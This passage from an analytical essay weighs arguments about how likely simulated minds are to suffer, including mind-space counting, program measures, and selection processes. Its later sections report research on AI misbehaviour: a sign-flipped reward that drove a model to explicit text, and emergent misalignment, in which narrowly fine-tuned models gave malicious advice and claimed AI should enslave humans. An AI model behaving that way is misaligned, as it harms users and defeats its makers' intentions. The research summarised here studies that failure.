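The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote about failures of imagination in 1962, four decades before the 9/11 Commission did. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) report that he described two ways forecasts can fail. On their reading, forecasters with a "failure of nerve" don't consider entirely new discoveries or technologies. Those with a "failure of imagination" have too poor a picture of the future to capture its complexity.

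Boyarskaya and colleagues point out that people fail to foresee harms even when they work through long, well-researched checklists, and that a checklist may narrow their idea of what can go wrong. As with the fault trees, people who have a list of dangers may stop looking for others. Boyarskaya and colleagues also read statements about possible harms in 35 papers by AI researchers, some of whom considered harm only in connection with war, governments or mass disasters.

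Clarke was writing about forecasts, but the 9/11 Commission was explaining a disaster that had already happened, so hindsight bias may have affected its diagnosis. Hindsight bias is people's tendency to think an event was more predictable once they know it happened. Yudkowsky describes a test of this bias by Kamin and Rachlinski, based on a real lawsuit. A city had decided not to hire a watchman for a drawbridge that could cause a flood if blocked. Participants had to call the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%.

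Among people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Others also learned that a flood had happened, and 57% of them found the city negligent. A warning to avoid hindsight bias made almost no difference, since 56% of the people who got it still found the city negligent.

Support theory suggests one reason for this. After a disaster, people know in detail how it happened, but they lump together all the threats that came to nothing as other warnings, so the disaster is the only possibility they have unpacked.

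People can also list an event but leave out the reason someone would cause it, as the Federal Aviation Administration's analysts did with suicide hijackings. That omission matters just as much when people ask who would ever torture a sim.

People can also learn too narrow a lesson from hindsight. Yudkowsky complains that after the September 11 attacks the authorities banned box-cutters from aeroplanes but didn't learn to prepare for unexpected disasters in general. In effect, they added one branch to the fault tree without assigning more probability to "all other problems".

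### Dennett's warning about necessity

Philosophers make claims about what is impossible more often than they make forecasts. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett warned them against mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. For example, someone who cannot imagine how a program could feel pain may conclude that no program ever could, while someone else may conclude that a perfect simulation of a suffering brain must suffer because they cannot imagine it feeling nothing.

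A failed attempt to imagine something can still be evidence if the attempt was a good one. Suppose there is an even chance that a route to some outcome exists, and that a team of experts would find it 80% of the time if it did. If they find nothing, the chance that it exists falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%.

If someone would find a route to a disaster only 10% of the time when one exists, their failure to find one lowers the chance that it exists only from 50% to about 47%. A person who says "I can't think of how that would happen" after a minute's thought has therefore given almost no evidence against it. The same words from someone who has studied the problem for years deserve more weight, but only if people with that training usually find such routes when they exist.

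### Many routes to vast suffering

The Center for Reducing Suffering's essay *Non-Negligible* argues against dismissing s-risks as too improbable to matter, mainly because many separate routes lead to them. People might inflict suffering on purpose, cause it as a side effect of other goals, as in factory farming, or spread the kind of suffering that already exists in nature. Even if each route is very unlikely, the chance that at least one of them leads to vast suffering is higher than the chance that any particular one does.

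People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. Yudkowsky gives the example of seven events that each have a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. He makes the same argument about human extinction, which could happen in many ways, including some nobody has foreseen.

The argument is valid, but its strength depends on the numbers. Ten independent routes with a probability of 1% each give a total of about 9.6%, while ten routes at one in a billion each give only about one in 100 million. Even at one in a million each, it would take about 10,000 routes to reach a total of 1%. The essay doesn't estimate the probability of any route, so it shows that the total is larger than its parts but not that it is large.

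The argument is also a form of unpacking, so it can persuade people more than it should. Few people can intuitively tell one in a hundred from one in a million. Someone who never gives a route less than 1% will reach a combined probability of at least 63% after listing 100 independent routes, however far-fetched they are.

Routes also often depend on the same conditions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that civilisation ever builds computers large enough to run enormous numbers of minds, and that ten routes would each have a 50% chance if it did. Each route has a probability of 0.5%. Treating the routes as independent gives a total of about 4.9%, but the true total can't be more than 1%, because every route needs the computers.

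Engineers underestimate the risk of disaster when they assume that safety systems will fail independently. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. A society that relies on several safeguards against mass suffering could likewise lose them all at once, for example if one government controls them.

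The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that s-risks don't all depend on the same conditions. Even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, factory farming could still expand and authoritarian governments could still oppress vast numbers of people. This is a good argument about s-risks in general, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the odds that simulated beings will be tortured, which could happen only if programs can feel.

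The essay also claims that avoiding an s-risk means avoiding every route to it. That is true, but a single development can close many routes at once. If civilisation never spreads beyond Earth and never builds conscious machines, most routes to suffering on an astronomical scale disappear. The essay predicts that future technologies will open routes to suffering that nobody can imagine yet. This is a fair reason to give the residual category some probability, but the essay doesn't account for unknown technologies that could prevent suffering in equally unforeseen ways.

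Its appeal to history is stronger because it adds evidence, not just more entries to a list. People have repeatedly caused suffering on a huge scale, through cruelty and through indifference to the animals and people who got in their way. This makes it harder to claim that nobody would have a motive, but it doesn't show that the victims will include programs or how many victims there will be.

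## What the space of possible minds can say about how rare a kind of mind is

People can judge the odds of an outcome by listing routes to it. Shmi instead reasoned from the range of possible minds, without considering how any of them would arise. The "tiny speck" argument in MinibearRex's thread seems to run like this:

1. Every mind is a program that some Turing machine could run.
2. Any class of programs makes up a definite share of all programs.
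3. Tortured minds, in the human sense of torture, make up a tiny share.
4. A kind of mind that makes up a tiny share of all programs is unlikely ever to exist.

Both sides can accept, at least for the sake of argument, that minds are programs, because if no program can be a mind, nobody needs to worry about sims. Yampolskiy counts a program as a mind if it would show intelligence in a suitable body, real or virtual. Some minds that fit this definition may feel nothing, so the class of minds may be much larger than the class of those that can suffer.

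Even if a kind of mind makes up only a small share of possible minds, wedrifid objects that this doesn't give it a small chance of existing, because nobody draws minds at random. But the claims about shares have problems even before that inference.

### "All minds" and "no minds"

In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky considers the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. A trillion bits can form 2^(10^12) different strings, a number about 300 billion digits long. He points out that a claim about all these minds therefore has 2^(10^12) chances to be false, since one exception would disprove it.

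Shmi quoted only this half of the argument. Yudkowsky goes on to say that a claim that at least one mind has some property has just as many chances to be true. He warns equally against saying that all minds do something and saying that none do. The full passage therefore doesn't support the view that tortured minds are rare, and if anything it suggests that the space of possible minds contains some.

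Yudkowsky also describes how people conclude that a kind of mind can't exist. They imagine themselves in its place, think of reasons not to behave as it does, and assume it would act on the same reasons. Like the homeowner's failure of imagination, this one makes estimates too low.

Neither half of the argument establishes what share of minds has a given trait. If exactly one mind in the group suffers, "some minds suffer" is true and "all minds suffer" is false. The same is true if every mind but one suffers, although the share of suffering minds is then almost 100% instead of almost zero. The 2^(10^12) chances also aren't independent draws. For example, the claim that every mind in the group fits on a 125-gigabyte drive can't be false, however many minds there are, because it follows from the trillion-bit limit.

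Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* repeats the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, which give 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. It adds that people can still think about what most designs are like. The usual diagram of mind design space, with all humans in a tiny dot, is only a sketch. Nobody has measured its regions, though the diagram may give the impression that somebody has already worked out what most designs are like.

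### Why a share needs a measure

Without the trillion-bit limit, there are infinitely many minds. Yampolskiy's proof starts with a mind whose favourite number is N. Copying the mind and changing its favourite number to N + 1 produces a different mind, and the process can go on forever.

The share of these minds that have an odd favourite number depends on the order in which one counts them. Counting in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and so on gives a share that approaches one half. Counting two odd numbers before each even one, in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, and so on, gives a share that approaches two thirds, even though the minds are the same. *Eternal inflation and its implications*, a physics paper about universes that produce infinitely many regions, uses this reordering of the whole numbers to show that a share of an infinite set depends on how one cuts the set off.

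Giving every mind the same probability doesn't work either. *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (2012) notes that no probability distribution gives equal weight to every member of a countably infinite set, meaning an infinite set whose members can be put in a numbered list. Probabilities have to add up to 1, but equal weights on infinitely many members add up to infinity if each is above zero, and to zero if each is zero.

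A limit on length makes the set finite, but people still have to decide what to weight equally. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with an old puzzle about a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle. The puzzle is usually to find the chance that the chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is one third if both ends of the chord are random points on the circle, one half if its midpoint is a random point along a radius, and one quarter if its midpoint is a random point anywhere inside the circle. Each method treats a different set of points as equally likely, and nobody can choose between them without knowing what process produces the chord.

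People also use counts of possible minds to argue that something is likely. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises an argument that future AIs may well deceive their makers because more possible AIs would do so than wouldn't. Anyone who rejects this inference should also be wary of Shmi's inference that something is unlikely because there are few possible minds of the relevant kind.

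### Two ways to weigh programs

The simplest measure gives equal weight to all programs of some fixed length. If there are a million such programs, each gets a weight of one millionth.

Another well-known measure, the universal distribution, favours short programs. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in the 1960s as part of a general theory of prediction. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains it with coin flips. Someone feeds random bits to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and looks at what comes out. A particular program of 10 bits has a 1 in 2^10 chance of turning up, and each extra bit halves the chance. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives the probability of an output s as

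P(s) = the sum of 2^(−|x|) over all programs x that produce s,

where |x| is the length of x in bits. In this version, no complete program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* adds that the shortest programs for an output account for most of its probability.

A toy programming language shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Its programs are either 4 or 20 bits long. Each 4-bit program starts with 0, and its other three bits determine which of eight signals it repeats forever. Each 20-bit program starts with 1, and its other 19 bits describe a pattern of signals. Suppose eight of these patterns are also one signal repeated forever.

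There are 2^19, or 524,288, programs of 20 bits, and eight of them repeat one signal forever. If all the 20-bit programs count equally, that is a share of 1 in 65,536. If coin flips choose each bit instead, the eight 4-bit programs that do the same have a combined probability of 8 × 2^(−4), or one half, and the eight 20-bit ones add less than one in 100,000. Repeating one signal forever is about 33,000 times as common under the coin-flip measure.

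But equal weights don't always make such a property rare. Müller shows that equal weights can reproduce the universal distribution if the computer ignores any bits after a complete program. In the toy language, half of all 20-bit strings start with 0. In each of these, the first 4 bits are a complete program and the computer ignores the other 16, so just over half of all 20-bit strings encode a program that repeats one signal forever.

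| What gets weight | Share that repeat one signal forever |
|---|---|
| Each 20-bit program equally | 1 in 65,536 |
| Each program by its chance in coin flips | Just over one half |
| Each 20-bit string equally, ignoring unused bits | Just over one half |

Someone who counts all programs of the same length equally still has to decide whether strings that differ only in unused bits are different programs.

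The universal distribution makes repetition common because repetition takes few bits to specify. It might not make torture common, since nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify a program that suffers.

### The choice of programming language

Both measures depend on the programming language. Müller demonstrates this with a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program that prints the string, so it gives the string a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Müller's second machine prints the string if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise passes the remaining bits to the ordinary machine. It can run everything the ordinary machine can, with one extra bit of input, but it gives the string a probability of more than one half.

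Someone could likewise design a language in which a single bit starts a simulation of a tortured mind, which would make such minds very common among its programs. Someone else could make them extremely rare by requiring a long password before any such simulation.

One reply from supporters of the universal distribution is that the probabilities on any two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor, however long the output is. But for Müller's two machines this factor is at least 2^999,999, so a kind of mind with a tiny share of the probability on one machine can have most of it on the other.

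*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes the other reply, that the differences between machines disappear as more data come in. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit on the total error a bad starting point can cause. If the data follow a fixed rule, and that rule starts with weight w, the probabilities given to wrong predictions add up to no more than ln(1/w) over all time. For a weight of one half, the limit is about 0.7. For a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), it is about 693,000, so convergence could take a very long time. This reply doesn't help Shmi, because the claim was about what holds a priori, and nobody has data about sims that could correct a poor choice of language.

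Müller tried to remove the arbitrary choice of machine by giving each machine a weight. In his scheme, machines imitate each other at random, and those that are harder to imitate should come up less often. He proved that this process never produces stable weights for the set of all machines, and he argues that other attempts must fail too. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that the literature still describes predictions of this kind as highly dependent on the machine.

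People could agree to ignore machines as contrived as Müller's second one, and he himself thinks 2^(−1,000,000) is clearly a better answer than one half. But languages that nobody designed to favour a particular result can also give different answers. The lambda calculus and combinatory logic are two very simple programming languages that can compute the same things. In *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing*, David, Grygiel and colleagues (2009) found that a long random program almost never contains a given self-contained piece of code in the lambda calculus, but almost always does in combinatory logic.

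Even the rule for measuring a program's length can reverse the answer. David and colleagues didn't count variables towards the length of a lambda-calculus program. Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues (2016), in *Combinatorics of λ-terms*, did count them, and gave a variable more length the further back in the program it refers. With this rule, almost all long lambda-calculus programs contain any given piece of code.

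If some piece of code were enough to make a program suffer, almost every long program would contain it under one convention and almost none would under another. But a program can contain code that it never runs. These results also describe what happens as program length grows without limit, and programs may have to be extremely long before the results apply. A particular pattern of k bits turns up about once in every 2^k random bits. A trillion random bits would therefore contain many of the possible 40-bit patterns but almost none of the 100-bit ones, and a mind presumably needs far more than 40 bits.

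### Most programs are not minds

Shmi compared tortured minds with all Turing machines, most of which do nothing interesting. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proved this for one common design, in which the tape has a left end and the machine stops working if its head moves off that end. A machine with n states has 2n rules, and each rule can be any of 4(n + 1) instructions, so there are (4(n + 1))^(2n) possible machines. There are 20,736 machines with two states, and the number grows very quickly as n increases.

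A random machine with very many states will probably enter a new state at each of its early steps. Nothing has yet fixed what it does in a new state, so it is equally likely to move left or right. It therefore moves like a person who tosses a coin to choose the direction of each step, and who will eventually walk off the end of a path with one end. Hamkins and Miasnikov conclude that, as the number of states grows, the share of machines that fall off the tape before they finish or repeat a state approaches 100%.

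They point out that the proof doesn't work for a tape that is endless in both directions. They also give an example from the programming language C++, where files with syntax errors won't run and far outnumber files without them. If we count the files with errors as programs that do nothing, almost all C++ programs do nothing.

Being rare among programs is therefore nothing special. Euphoric minds are also a tiny speck among Turing machines, and so are spreadsheets. Someone who wants to know whether tortured minds are unusual as minds has to divide one small share by another:

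share of minds that are tortured = (share of programs that are tortured minds) / (share of programs that are minds).

Suppose, for example, that one program in 10^30 is a mind. If one program in 10^31 is a tortured mind, then a tenth of all minds are tortured, but if one program in 10^60 is a tortured mind, then only one mind in 10^30 is tortured. In both cases, tortured minds are "a tiny speck in the ocean of possible Turing machines".

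Torture may not have a definite share among all programs, because even something as basic as stopping can lack one. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) studied languages in which every output has a program about as short as in any other language. They proved that the share of programs up to a given length that eventually stop never settles on a fixed value as the length increases.

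### Why nobody can sort the programs one by one

A fixed language has finitely many programs up to a given length, so in principle someone could examine each one. Yampolskiy imagines listing every mind this way, by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that encode minds, but it is difficult to recognise which ones do.

*Rice's Theorem* explains the main obstacle. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever print "help".

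The theorem may not apply directly to suffering. East Carolina University's *Rice's Theorem* explains that the theorem covers a set of programs only if every program that gives the same results as a member is also in the set. But two programs could give the same results while only one of them suffers as it runs.

But a similar argument works for suffering itself. Suppose a program searches for a whole-number solution to an equation and simulates a mind in agony only if it finds one. If the search involves no suffering, the program will suffer only if the equation has a solution. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no method can determine this for every equation, so no method can determine for every program whether it will suffer.

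People can still work out the answer for particular programs. Yampolskiy suggests a time limit on the test, which avoids the problem by ignoring whatever a program does later. People can also sometimes find a share without sorting every case. No general procedure can tell whether any given Turing machine will ever finish, but Hamkins and Miasnikov showed that almost none of the machines they studied do. Rice's theorem therefore rules out finding the share of tortured minds by running a perfect torture detector on every program, but it doesn't prove that the share is unknowable.

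### What counts as torture

The commenter with the deleted account asked for a definition, and the definition can enormously change the size of the class. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, including in digital minds, argues in *Which Computations Do I Care About?* that asking which things can suffer is unlike asking which things have mass, because people first have to choose what they mean by "suffering". His own definition includes digital minds that run the right algorithms, on any kind of hardware and with or without bodies.

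In a narrow sense, "the human notion of torture" that Shmi spoke of requires a victim who feels something like human pain and someone who inflicts it on purpose. The case of the prisoner in the virtual cell meets both conditions, but that of the distressed power-grid controller meets neither. A much broader definition would include any state that a mind would give up a great deal to escape. The grid controller's distress might then count, and so might the state of a game-playing program that badly wants to win and always loses.

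The broad definition also has to specify how long the state must last. If a single episode is enough, the class includes nearly every human who has ever lived, and probably most minds that have strong preferences but limited power. If the state must last for most of the mind's existence, the class is much smaller.

Strong dislike may not be much rarer than strong liking among possible minds, because a program that gives its situation a score of +100 might need only a minus sign to give it −100 instead. But minds usually try to leave situations they dislike, so the altered mind will stay in that state only if something prevents it from escaping. The comparison also doesn't show how common either kind of mind is.

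People can go wrong by switching definitions mid-argument. They might show that tortured minds are common under the broad definition, then picture each one as a prisoner in agony. Or they might show that torture is rare under the narrow definition, then dismiss every other kind of suffering in programs. Shmi's argument risks the second mistake, because suffering sims can be a concern even if their suffering doesn't resemble human torture.

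### Specific and general properties

The best argument that tortured minds are rare is that each specific property they need reduces the share of possible designs that qualify. In Arbital's example, a billion yes-or-no choices specify a mind's design. Requiring one particular setting rules out half of all designs, and each further requirement halves the remainder. If torture requires 100 particular settings, only about one design in 10^30 qualifies. Humanlike pain probably requires many more, since it involves a body, or a model of one, along with memory, attention and fear. Yet even with 100 settings fixed, 2^999,999,900 designs qualify, so a tiny share of designs can include a vast number of minds.

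The universal distribution may not help. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the standard result that any machine with a description of ℓ bits contributes at least 2^(−ℓ) times its own output probabilities to the total. This guarantees a minimum weight for every mind that is a program, but for a mind that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that minimum is only about one in 10^301.

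A class can be large even if each of its members takes many bits to describe. Most million-bit strings can't be described in much less than a million bits, yet the short phrase "more ones than zeros" covers almost exactly half of them. A short description doesn't guarantee a large class, since "all zeros" covers only one string. But the amount of detail needed to describe a single tortured mind doesn't show that tortured minds are rare.

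A property can also be common because many different designs produce it. Suppose a mind suffers if its design has any one of 1,000 different sets of 20 settings. Each set occurs in about one design in a million, but about one design in a thousand has at least one of them.

How many possible minds can suffer therefore depends on what suffering requires. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a small cloud, in a large space of possible intelligences, and he lists fear, anger and a drive for self-preservation among the features that natural selection gave animals. If suffering requires most of those features, it is probably rare among possible minds. If it requires only that a system rates its own state as bad and tries to change it, suffering could be common among minds that have goals. Researchers don't agree on a theory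 of consciousness that would settle the question, so Shmi had no basis for calling the class of suffering minds tiny, except perhaps on the narrowest definition of torture.

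## How the way minds are made changes the odds

In MinibearRex's thread, wedrifid called the odds of sim torture "almost entirely unrelated" to how much of mind design space is taken up by machines that torture. wedrifid reasoned that people would build such a machine either deliberately or through a comparatively tiny error while trying to build a benevolent AI.

Shmi had asked about the victims, while wedrifid was talking about the machine that tortures them. One machine could run billions of victims, so there may be far more victims than machines. But the objection applies to both, because nobody picks either at random from all possible programs.

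### Adding up the processes

A selection process is whatever decides which possible minds come to exist, such as evolution, human design or the training of an AI program. Suppose that the first process makes n₁ minds, each with a chance q₁ of being of a certain kind, that the second makes n₂ minds with a chance q₂, and so on. The expected number of minds of that kind is

E = n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + n₃q₃ + …

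The chance that at least one such mind exists can't be higher than E. If E is very small and the minds' fates are independent, the chance is almost equal to E.

Human minds show that a kind of mind can be common even if it makes up a tiny share of possible designs. If only one possible design in 10^100 were human, someone who drew a trillion designs at random would have about a 1 in 10^88 chance of finding even one human. Yet more than 8 billion humans are alive, because human parents practically always have human children, which makes q about 1 for that process.

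This may seem only to move the puzzle back to how evolution found human minds, but evolution builds on arrangements that already work rather than starting afresh with each attempt. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges describes a creationist argument that overlooks this. Creationists count the possible arrangements of, say, the amino acids in a protein, point out that only a tiny fraction of them work, and conclude that nothing could find a working one at random.

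A lock with 100 dials of ten digits each has 10^100 combinations, and a burglar who tries them at random has almost no chance of opening it. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the burglar needs to move the dials at most 900 steps. Natural selection and AI training get similar feedback along the way, so they can reach designs that random search would almost certainly never find.

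The processes that make minds get feedback on only some traits, and other traits come along because they are useful or hard to avoid. Pain is probably widespread among animals because it helps them avoid injury, not because most possible minds feel it. In the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, the post's writer gives a similar example. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, most would produce blobs of brain and very few would produce legs, yet actual animals that intelligent usually have legs.

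A large class of possible minds can also have no actual members. Suppose that 99% of possible minds take no interest in anything outside their own memory. They would soon starve in the wild, and no company would pay for them. If such minds never evolve and nobody builds them, q is zero for every process and none of them exist.

The table applies the sum to suffering sims, with invented numbers.

| Process | Sims made | Chance that each one suffers severely | Expected number |
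|---|---|---|---|
| A cruel operator runs sims to hurt them | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Researchers simulate past societies | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Companies run useful programs | 1 trillion | 1 in a million | 1 million |
| Somebody draws designs at random | 1,000 | 1 in 10^100 | 1 in 10^97 |

The share of design space affects only the last row. If that share were one in a thousand instead of one in 10^100, the expected total would rise from 1,011,000 to 1,011,001 sims.

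The share of programs that suffer can still matter in a more limited way. Suppose engineers choose programs for efficiency and accuracy, and neither quality is related to suffering. They will then choose suffering programs about as often as these occur among the efficient, accurate programs they are likely to find. That group is much narrower than all possible programs and is weighted toward designs that are easy to find.

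Nobody knows what this narrower group looks like. In the 2012 thread, stcredzero thought the AIs that researchers could soon build might be spread across a large region of design space. Another commenter, Maelin, wondered how much such AIs would overlap with the kinds of intelligence evolution can produce, but had no good argument either way. The overlap matters because evolved minds are the only ones known to suffer. If engineers make sims by copying human brains, the overlap will be nearly complete, and the copies will be able to suffer if any program can.

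### Sims that someone hurts on purpose

*Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) describes several ways simulations could cause suffering on a huge scale. The most obvious is cruelty. A cruel person today has to find victims among those already alive, because human biology makes it hard to create many new ones. Someone with the right software could create millions of victims, hide them in a small computer and perhaps make them suffer more than any animal can.

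This can happen only if programs can suffer, a cruel person gets hold of suitable sims and enough computing power, and everyone else fails to notice or intervene. The motive is the most plausible condition, since history has had many torturers. Access is harder to judge because it depends on how cheap sims become and who controls the computers that run them. No accident is needed, however, because a torturer who gets this far will cause suffering every time.

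Saad also suggests that people or AIs could use sims to make threats, for example by moving uncooperative digital minds into unpleasant simulations so that others obey. But a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. And a target who can't tell a suffering program from a good imitation could be frightened by the imitation, which would be easier to make and would hurt nobody. Threats should therefore produce victims mainly when they fail or when the target can check that the suffering is real.

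Saad mentions that torturers might be deterred if someone ran sims of people with cruel impulses and punished those who acted on them. Anyone tempted to torture would then have some reason to worry that they were one of these sims. The plan would work only on torturers who take that possibility seriously, and the punishments could add to the number of suffering sims.

### Simulations for research and entertainment

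Researchers might simulate whole civilisations to study how they collapse, or rerun evolution or wars. To learn how often something happens, they would have to run the simulation many times, which would make n large. Games could also make n large. In *StarCraft II* and *Civilization*, players send simulated fighters into battle, and Saad notes that dozens of them typically die in a round. Today's characters presumably feel nothing, but characters in a later game might, without its players knowing.

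This route requires more than realistic behaviour. A game character can scream and run away without feeling fear, just as an actor can, and a studio has no reason to pay for feelings that players can't detect. Saad's rule of thumb is that the more computing power a type of simulation needs, the less likely people are to run it. He expects simulations without conscious minds to outnumber simulations with them, even if conscious simulated minds come to outnumber humans. To replace experiments on animals, researchers might also choose sims that feel nothing or have only pleasant experiences.

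The argument is weaker for research that depends on the inner workings of a mind. A historian who wants to know roughly how a famine spreads can use simple rules for each villager, but a psychiatrist testing a treatment for despair may need a model so close to a real brain that it despairs too. How much suffering such research causes depends on how many useful questions need models that detailed, and on whether ethics committees treat the models as patients or as software.

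### Suffering as a by-product of useful work

The distressed power-grid program is a small example of this route. Saad describes two larger versions. Companies might replace human staff with virtual workers and find that the most productive ones are anxious and intensely focused. A superintelligent AI might make predictions or test plans by running vast numbers of smaller programs, some of which could suffer. Saad cites Tomasik's work on the second possibility.

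This route could involve more minds than any other, since people have every reason to run useful programs in enormous numbers. It doesn't require anyone to be cruel, but it does require a connection between usefulness and suffering. Either the task can't be done without something that amounts to suffering, or the cheapest way of doing it happens to involve some.

Evolution seems to have produced such a connection, since pain protects animals from injury. But engineers have options that evolution lacked. They can build a robot that withdraws its arm in response to a damage signal, and the signal need not hurt. Constant distress might also make virtual workers less productive, as it often does people. Saad accepts that virtual workers might lead happy lives, but sees no reason to think that what is profitable will also be good for them.

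Which side is right depends on what suffering requires. If suffering requires something close to a brain, q may be practically zero for this route, no matter how many programs companies run.

### A small error in a well-meant design

wedrifid's other route begins with people who want a benevolent AI and get something slightly wrong. Saad gives examples of how this might lead to suffering sims. Designers might give a superintelligent system the values of a kind person who happens not to care about suffering in small programs. The system might wrongly conclude that none of its subprograms are conscious, or mistake their bad experiences for good ones.

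A random change to a computer program usually makes it crash or produce nonsense. This route matters only if some small errors change what a system pursues but leave it as capable as before. The AI company OpenAI once made an error like this, on a small and harmless scale.

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model, a program that continues a piece of text, to write what people preferred. In one task, people read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and chose the most positive and happy one. Their instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. A second program learned from these choices to give any continuation a score, r. The language model then trained to maximise

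r − βK,

where K measures how far its writing had moved from that of the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty for this. Without the penalty, the model would have found strange, incoherent text that happened to score well.

While rewriting the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the whole reward, r − βK. That alone would have given −r + βK, which favours text that is both unpleasant and unnatural, so the result would usually have been gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, which left the model maximising −r − βK. Training therefore pushed it towards the lowest possible scores while keeping its prose natural. It soon produced nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

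A formula in the paper shows how much reversing a sign can change the odds. Ideally, training multiplies the original probability of each continuation by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that r/β is 3 for a cheerful continuation and −3 for an obscene one. Training multiplies the first probability by about 20 and the second by about 0.05. With the sign reversed, the two factors are swapped, and the odds of the obscene text against the cheerful one are about 160,000 times what they would have been without the bug.

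The bug is good evidence that a small mistake can make a system competently pursue the opposite of its intended goal. Any harm was limited to the people who had to read the output. The team noticed the problem as soon as they looked, and suggested that labellers should be able to stop a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line. A similar error could lead to vast suffering only if nobody caught it in time, the system was powerful enough to run huge numbers of sims, and its intended goal was something like the welfare of minds. The last condition matters because reversing a goal such as writing cheerful prose would only produce unpleasant prose.

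### Bad code and broad misalignment

A sign error reverses the goal researchers were training for. Training on one narrow task can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), a language model trained to write insecure code without telling the user also began to give malicious advice and claim that AI should enslave humans.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, it wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time when given similar requests. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o grade the answers for harm.

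Other researchers have since found the same effect with other models and training data. Turner and colleagues used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment with a larger model and financial data. The studies didn't all use the same tests, so small differences between the rows mean little.

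| Model | Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% |
| Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | Bad advice on medicine, finance or sport | Up to 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Risky financial data | 40.7%, up from 0% |

Training on the same insecure code did not have a similar effect when the users in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security, and neither did training on secure code. Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on number sequences that the model had produced when instructed to be evil, but left the instruction out of the training data. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. This training also caused misaligned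 answers, especially when the questions were formatted like the training examples.

These comparisons help in judging Shmi's argument. Every version of GPT-4o has the same set of possible internal settings, so the share of settings that would produce hostile answers was the same in each experiment. Yet the rate of hostile answers rose from 0% to 20%, or hardly moved, depending on the training data. Someone who knew the share but not the training data could not have predicted these results.

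Whether this counts as a "tiny error" depends on whether one measures the bad training data or the change to the model. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared, so a few bad examples in a large collection may have little effect. That study also found that further training on a small number of good examples greatly reduced the problem. But the change to the model can be very small. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that researchers have produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, one of the simplest additions to a network.

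Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. But Betley and colleagues found the effect in a model that never had safety training, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They warn that the exact rates they measured in that model are unreliable, because some of its answers were insecure code and hard to classify. Another team found an internal feature, which it called a "toxic persona", that became stronger during training on insecure code and then influenced answers on other subjects.

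A model's starting point matters as well as its training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but affected some questions much more than others. They could predict part of this pattern from the model's internal activity on the same questions before the narrow training began. In the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, researchers also undid some of the damage by adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty, which reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

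The sign-flip bug and emergent misalignment both concern behaviour, and neither shows whether a system suffers, however cruel or cheerful its answers are. Betley and colleagues add that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. For the small-error route, the results support only the claim that training can give a system traits its makers neither wanted nor expected. They don't show that suffering could be one of those traits.

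### The same inference in reverse

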